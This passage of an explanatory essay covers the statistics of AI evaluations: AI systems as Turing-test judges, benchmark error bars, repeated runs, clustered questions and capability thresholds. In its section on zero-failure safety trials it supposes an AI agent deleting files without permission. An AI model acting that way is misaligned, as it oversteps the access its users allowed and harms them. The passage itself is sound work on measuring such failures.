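Marcus mainly argues that the test measures gullibility, not intelligence. Jones and Bergen partly agree. They see ELIZA's 23% as partial confirmation that some judges are gullible or inattentive, and they propose treating the test as a measure of humanlikeness. Marcus accepts that today's systems are better than those of Eugene's generation. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a result from untrained judges should be called a "pass", and a larger sample of untrained judges won't settle that.

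### AI systems as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, which makes AI judges appealing. Rathi, Bergen and Jones note in *Judging the Judges* that the Turing test also evaluates the judge, because the test's merit depends on how well the judge can tell humans from machines. Several studies in 2026 evaluated AI systems as judges, with very different results.

In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), Hager, Rathi and colleagues turned 557 of Jones and Bergen's games into a test for AI judges. The judge reads two transcripts, one with a human witness and one with a machine, and must pick the human. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77.9% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 75.9%. The people who had played these games were right 54.6% of the time. GPTZero, a commercial program that detects AI-written text from statistical patterns, was right 89.4% of the time.

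The language models' averages conceal a large difference between two kinds of witness:

| Judge | Correct when the machine had no persona | Correct when the machine had a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Human judges in the original games | 69% | 40% |

Replacing the human judges with Claude would reverse the main result of the three-party study. People picked the machines with personas as the human more often than they picked the real humans, while Claude picked the real human slightly more often than not. Claude's verdicts are evidence that the transcripts contain clues about who is human, but they are a poor estimate of how often people would be fooled.

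The choice of AI judge also affects which machine looks most human. GPTZero did about equally well with and without personas, but it was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, which doesn't write like a language model. Claude and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA correctly every time. Hager and colleagues add that the best judges were newer than the machines they judged and may have been trained on text from them. Weaker models did worse than guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right in 40% of cases, nearly five standard errors below 50%.

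In the speech study, Li and colleagues tested nine AI models on 430 recorded dialogues. The models were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for people. The models' average fell below the 50% expected from random guessing because of the mix of recordings. The test contained 142 dialogues between humans, 144 between a human and a speech system, and 144 with entirely synthetic voices, so "machine" was the right answer for two thirds of them. A judge who always said "machine" would have scored 67%, more than any of the nine models. If human and machine recordings had counted equally, the models would have averaged about 50% and people 72%.

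Li and colleagues then trained a model for the task, using people's ratings of features such as rhythm, emotion and formality, and it was right 96% of the time. A specially trained judge can therefore be far better than people, which makes it useful for detecting machines but even less suitable as a substitute for an average interrogator.

Two smaller reports also found that AI judges did poorly. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people and 19 AI agents into group chats of four, where everyone tried to tell who was human. People scored 72%. The AI agents scored 47%, mainly because they called too many participants human, but they ran on only four fairly small models. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reported an experiment in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests.

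### A thousand verdicts from one model

An AI model can give a thousand verdicts in an afternoon, but they all share the same biases. Zhao and colleagues collected one verdict from each of 1,904 people and another 1,904 from repeated runs of GPT-4. On their scale, where zero means guessing, GPT-4 scored 0.79 when asked to pick the AI's answer but −1.11, much worse than guessing, when asked to pick the human's.

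Identifying the AI and identifying the human are logically the same task, since one answer always came from each. But GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer in both cases, which was usually right when it was looking for the AI and wrong when it was looking for the human. Repeating the test hundreds more times would have made the estimate of this error more precise, but would not have reduced the error. People are also biased, but their biases partly differ, so some of their errors cancel out in a large group.

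AI judges can differ widely. In the speech study, Baichuan-Audio judged 85% of the speech systems' recordings to be human, while SeaLLMs-Audio judged only 15% of the same recordings to be human. The standard deviation across the study's nine models is about 25 percentage points. An estimate of how AI judges in general respond therefore has a standard error of about 25 points if it uses one model, however many recordings that model hears, and about eight points if it averages all nine.

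This variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25 between two verdicts by the same model. By the design effect formula, a thousand verdicts from one model carry about as much information about AI judges in general as four independent verdicts. The large study by Zhang and colleagues used only ten AI judges, so it can support only weak claims about AI judges in general.

Even a large and varied set of AI judges is a sample of models, so an experimenter who wanted to use them in place of people would first have to show that their verdicts match those of human judges on the same conversations. The experimenter would have to repeat this check whenever the machine, the persona or the human judges changed, each time with a new sample of people. AI judges are more useful before the main experiment, for instance to identify a machine so easy to detect that there is no need to recruit people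 to test it.

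## Sample size and significance in AI capability evaluations

An AI capability evaluation works much like a Turing test, with tasks in place of judges. The system attempts a set of tasks, a person or program grades each attempt, and the evaluator reports the share of successes. A score on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) therefore has a sampling error for the same reason Eugene's 33% does. Running the system again on the same task is like giving the same judge another conversation, so extra runs have the same limits as extra verdicts from one judge.

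### Thirty questions in place of thirty judges

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students that AI developers often use as a benchmark, has two papers a year with 15 questions each. A model that gets 24 of the 30 questions right scores 80%, with a standard error of √(0.80 × 0.20 / 30), or 7.3 percentage points, and a 95% Wilson interval from 63% to 90%. A second model that gets 27 right has an interval from 74% to 97%, which overlaps most of the first.

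These intervals treat the 30 questions as a sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the usual starting point on this subject, assumes that an evaluation's questions are drawn at random from a much larger, unseen collection. Contest organizers don't choose questions that way, so the intervals are again a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of its February 2026 report, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Benchmark accuracy is enough to say which model did better on this year's exam papers, but a company that wants help with its own maths problems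 needs to know generalized accuracy. According to NIST, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### Why a hundred runs don't replace more questions

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can solve a question in one run and miss it in the next. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), by engineers at the job-search company Indeed, notes that even with the randomness setting at zero, differences in hardware and in how servers group requests can change the output. It cites a 2026 finding by Wang that this variation can be larger than that from sampling the data. An obvious remedy is to run the model many times and report the average.

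Miller's analysis shows how far this can help. Let *B* be the variance between questions, which measures how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to another. Let *W* be the average variance within a question, which comes from the luck of a single run. With *n* questions and *K* runs of each,

variance of the score = ( *B* + *W*/*K* ) / *n*

Running each question more times shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, so *B* = 1/12 and *W* = 1/6. The table applies these values to a 30-question test and compares it with a test that uses each question once.

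| Total answers | Standard error, 30 questions run repeatedly (points) | Standard error, every answer to a new question (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 120 (4 runs) | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| 300 (10 runs) | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 3,000 (100 runs) | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| No limit | 5.3 | 0 |

A hundred runs of the 30 questions provide less information than one run of 120 different questions. An evaluator who treated all 3,000 answers as independent would report an error of 0.9 points, but the correct error is nearly six times as large. In the terms used earlier for judges, two answers to the same question have a correlation of one third, so 30 questions can't provide more information than 90 independent ones, however often they are run.

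Benchmark accuracy concerns only these 30 questions, so the *B* term drops out and the error falls from 7.5 points with one run to 0.7 with a hundred. Repeated runs are therefore a good way to find out which model really did best on this year's exam papers.

The balance between *B* and *W* varies between benchmarks. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied a lot between questions. On problems about logical validity, the reverse was true. An evaluator who can afford more answers should add new questions to the table problems, while extra runs of the same questions would help more on the validity problems. NIST estimated these figures using mixed models, like the one described earlier for judges and witnesses, and data from 22 language models.

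Miller advises against setting the model's randomness to zero as a shortcut. On a true-or-false test with the same spread of chances, the model would then always give the answer it finds likelier, so a question it used to get right 60% of the time is now always right, and one it got right 40% of the time is always wrong. The variation within questions disappears, but the variance between them triples. With 30 questions, the standard error is back at 9.1 points, and repeating the test won't lower it.

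### Questions that share a source

Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller calculated how much accounting for these groups changed the standard errors for Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error about tripled, which makes those questions about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. On a maths test with 250 questions, each in ten languages, it almost doubled.

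Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by drawing many small tests from a large pool of results on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems. Each template in the set produces many versions of a problem with different names and numbers. The standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points for 100 problems from ten templates, with ten versions of each. Ordinary 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

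Programming tasks were less alike. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 software projects, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 chosen at random. Qiu also used the public results of ten earlier systems to predict how much precision a test concentrated in a few projects would lose. For tests with two or more projects, the prediction was within 3% of the median for 119 other systems. Benchmark planners can often look up how strongly results are correlated, which Turing test planners mostly have to guess.

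### Where the statistical advice conflicts

Miller recommends an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results tend to follow a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against this interval for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated 80,000 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and checked how often the intervals contained the true rate. The nominal 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating all rates as equally likely.

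For 24 right out of 30, the normal interval runs from 66% to 94% and the Wilson interval from 63% to 90%, so the choice between them would probably not change what anyone does with the result. But for 30 right out of 30, the normal formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, as if the model could never fail, while the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues are clearly right about scores near 0% or 100%, where many results on dangerous behaviour lie.

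The disagreement about related questions is harder to settle. Miller adjusts the standard error for groups of related questions. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, this adjustment also gave intervals that were too narrow when the test was small, and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage. The comparison gave the Bayesian model an advantage, because the simulated data came from the distributions it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried data that did not match those assumptions, and report that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than those based on the normal distribution.

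Qiu's results, which use real benchmark data, support the criticism of Miller's method. A related technique, which resamples whole projects from the test, produced 95% intervals that covered the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. A test built on one project contains no information about how projects differ. Bowyer and colleagues get that information from an assumed distribution, while Qiu gets it from earlier results. Earlier results seem to be the better source when they exist, and using them to widen the intervals restored coverage to about 94% on the programming tasks.

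The dispute concerns only smaller benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal interval for benchmarks with thousands of items, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions. Both also want evaluators to compare models question by question.

### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions, they tend to do badly on the same ones, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out when their scores are compared. If their scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, the paired comparison halves the variance from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, if each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 across questions and no variation between runs, the total variance of the difference falls from 1/6 to 1/12 per question.

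 (Miller prints 1/9, which appears to be a slip in the arithmetic.)

The mistake also affects Miller's estimate of the number of questions needed to detect a three-point difference with 80% power. Miller gets 969, but the stated assumptions give about 727. Under the same assumptions, a 30-question test can reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more if each model answers each question once. The smallest detectable gap falls to 17 points with ten runs per question and to 15 with unlimited runs.

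An exact test makes no assumptions about difficulty and uses only the questions that one model solves and the other misses. If there are six such questions and the same model solves all six, the two-sided p-value is 0.03, but with five it is 0.06. On a single run of 30 questions, the smallest lead that can be significant is therefore six questions, or 20 percentage points, and a lead of six is significant only if the weaker model never solves a question that the stronger one misses.

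### Epoch AI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which gives results for six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. No model met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

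*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains the scoring of an October edition with earlier models. The tasks fall into five categories and include planning research projects and designing graphics. A score is the share of rubric items the output meets, and 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

The number of tasks and how much the gap varies between them determine how strong a conclusion the gap supports. The number of rubric items matters much less, because a model that misreads its instructions will fail many items at once. The table shows the 95% margin of error on the average gap for two assumed amounts of variation.

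| Tasks | Margin if the gap has a standard deviation of 20 points | Margin if it is 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±25 | ±37 |
| 10 | ±14 | ±21 |
| 20 | ±9 | ±14 |
| 40 | ±6 | ±10 |

A 17-point gap could easily be due to luck in the choice of tasks if there were only five tasks, but it would be hard to explain that way with 20 or more. The five category averages alone can't rule out luck, because if the models were equally good, one would still lead in all five categories about 6% of the time.

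The graders are another source of error. A grader who prefers one model's style may favour it on every task, and adding tasks would not remove that bias, just as collecting a thousand verdicts from one AI judge would not remove the judge's biases. Epoch could measure the effect by having two people grade the same outputs without knowing which model produced them.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. This makes sense in a test of what is left to automate. But if evaluators remove the tasks that models can do, the models' failure on every remaining task is partly due to the selection, and the average understates how much of Epoch's work they can handle.

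A different set of tasks reversed the ranking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first despite its poor results in software engineering. Both results can be true, since a model can be better at Epoch's kind of work and worse at chip design. If Epoch used at least 20 or so tasks and graded them fairly, the gap on those tasks is good evidence that Claude Fable 5.2 does Epoch's work better, but weak evidence about work in general.

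Epoch's 100% mark is also a standard rather than a measured human baseline. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would reject or revise every one of the models' outputs if a person had submitted it, but employees' first drafts presumably need revision too. If graders gave those drafts an average of 85%, Claude Fable 5.2 would be close to the human level while still failing every task. Measuring the baseline would add another sampling error, from the choice of people. With ten employees whose averages have a standard deviation of ten points, the standard error of the baseline would be about three points.

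A model that matches people on average may still have different strengths. NIST found only a weak relationship between how difficult question writers thought a science question was and how difficult it was for language models. A model that scores the same as people on one mix of questions could therefore score differently from them on another.

### No failures in 30 trials

Safety evaluators often look for behaviour they hope never to see. Suppose they give an AI agent 30 chances to delete files without permission, and it never does. The observed rate is 0%, but the true rate could be well above zero.

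If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 30 clean trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

The upper bound is therefore about 10%, as it was for a machine that gets through 30 random conversations undetected, and 300 clean trials bring it down to 1.0%. A convenient approximation is three divided by the number of trials, so showing that a rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. (The bound is one-sided. The upper end of an exact two-sided 95% interval for 0 of 30 is 11.6%.)

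An agent that misbehaves 1% of the time would get through 30 trials without a failure 74% of the time. If a company used it for a million similar tasks, it would misbehave about 10,000 times. One failure in 300 trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%, but that change matters less than what evaluators can learn about the cause of the failure.

The 300 trials also have to cover different situations. If they are ten runs each of 30 situations, and the agent always behaves the same way in a given situation, the evaluators have in effect observed 0 failures in 30 trials, and the bound is still about 10%. When no run fails, the results can't show how similar repeated runs are. As with Qiu's single-project tests, the evaluators need evidence from elsewhere, such as an earlier model that sometimes failed.

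### Who has to prove what

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government has agreed to act, for instance by adding safeguards. If the threshold is passing as human in 30% of games, an evaluator needs the lower bound of the confidence interval to be above 30% to show that a model exceeds it, and the upper bound to be below 30% to show that it doesn't. A score whose interval includes 30% supports neither claim.

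With 30 trials and one-sided 95% bounds, 14 or more successes show that the true rate is above 30%, and 4 or fewer show that it is below 30%. Results from 5 to 13, including Eugene's 10, don't settle whether the rate is above or below 30%. The next table shows how often each outcome occurs for models with different true rates.

| True rate | Shown to be below 30% | Undecided | Shown to be above 30% |
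|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| 20% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| 30% | 3% | 93% | 4% |
| 40% | 0% | 71% | 29% |
| 50% | 0% | 29% | 71% |

Most of these tests are undecided near the threshold, so whether safeguards apply depends largely on the rule for undecided results. If safeguards apply only when a test proves the ability, a model with a true rate of 40% would go without them 71% of the time. If they apply unless a test rules the ability out, this model would almost never go without them, but a model with a true rate of 20% would get unnecessary safeguards 74% of the time. With 300 trials, a test would rule the ability out for the 20% model about 99% of the time and prove it for the 40% model about 97% of the time.

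The party that chooses the size of the test should usually carry the burden of proof. If a developer may proceed until somebody proves that its model has a dangerous ability, the developer benefits from running few trials. This is also a reason to use equivalence tests.

Saying that a model cannot pass as human is also a broader claim than saying that it can. One successful prompt is enough to show that it can, but a failed prompt shows only that this prompt failed. GPT-4-Turbo's 3% at Canterbury, for example, rules out a 30% fooling rate for the formal student it played, but not for the same model with a better persona. Evaluators call the search for the best prompts and tools elicitation. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, includes elicitation experiments in its guidance for automated evaluations.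 Too little elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, so evaluators can wrongly conclude that it cannot do something, however many trials they run. Claims that a model can do something may instead overstate its ability. Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train models to do well on a benchmark, which can raise the score without a matching improvement in real work.

Epoch now partly automates basic charts because Claude Fable 5.1 gets them right at the first attempt "most of the time". Five acceptable charts in five attempts would be enough to show a success rate above 50%, but showing a rate above 90% would take 29 in a row. The lower standard is reasonable when a person can check the chart and ask for another, but not for an action that nobody can undo.

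NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, which was open for comment until the end of March 2026, treats uncertainty more generally. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, it recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against extending results beyond what the benchmark covers. Evaluators who apply a pass threshold also have to specify which bound must clear the threshold, at what confidence level, and what happens when neither bound does.

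### What to report

Miller suggests printing the number of questions, the number of groups and the standard error with every score. An author checklist reprinted in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to state which sources of variation their error bars cover, how they calculated them and under what assumptions. For a threshold result, a useful report would contain these items:

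- the exact claim, the threshold, the confidence level and the rule for undecided results, with the date on which the evaluators fixed them
- the model version, prompts, tools and time limits, and how much effort went into elicitation
- how the evaluators chose the tasks, what wider set of tasks they represent, and which ones they removed and why
- the number of successes and trials as counts, with the number of separate tasks, task sources and runs per task
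- the number of graders, what they knew about the systems, how often they agreed, and how they scored partial or unclear results
- the bound that the claim depends on, the method behind it, and whether it covers new tasks or only new runs of the same ones
- the planned sample size, the stopping rule, any exclusions, and the chance that the test would have detected a model just over the threshold
- the human baseline, if the claim involves one, with the number of people, how the evaluators recruited them and what instructions and rewards they had
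- every other model, prompt and scoring rule that the evaluators tried, including those that gave a less convenient answer
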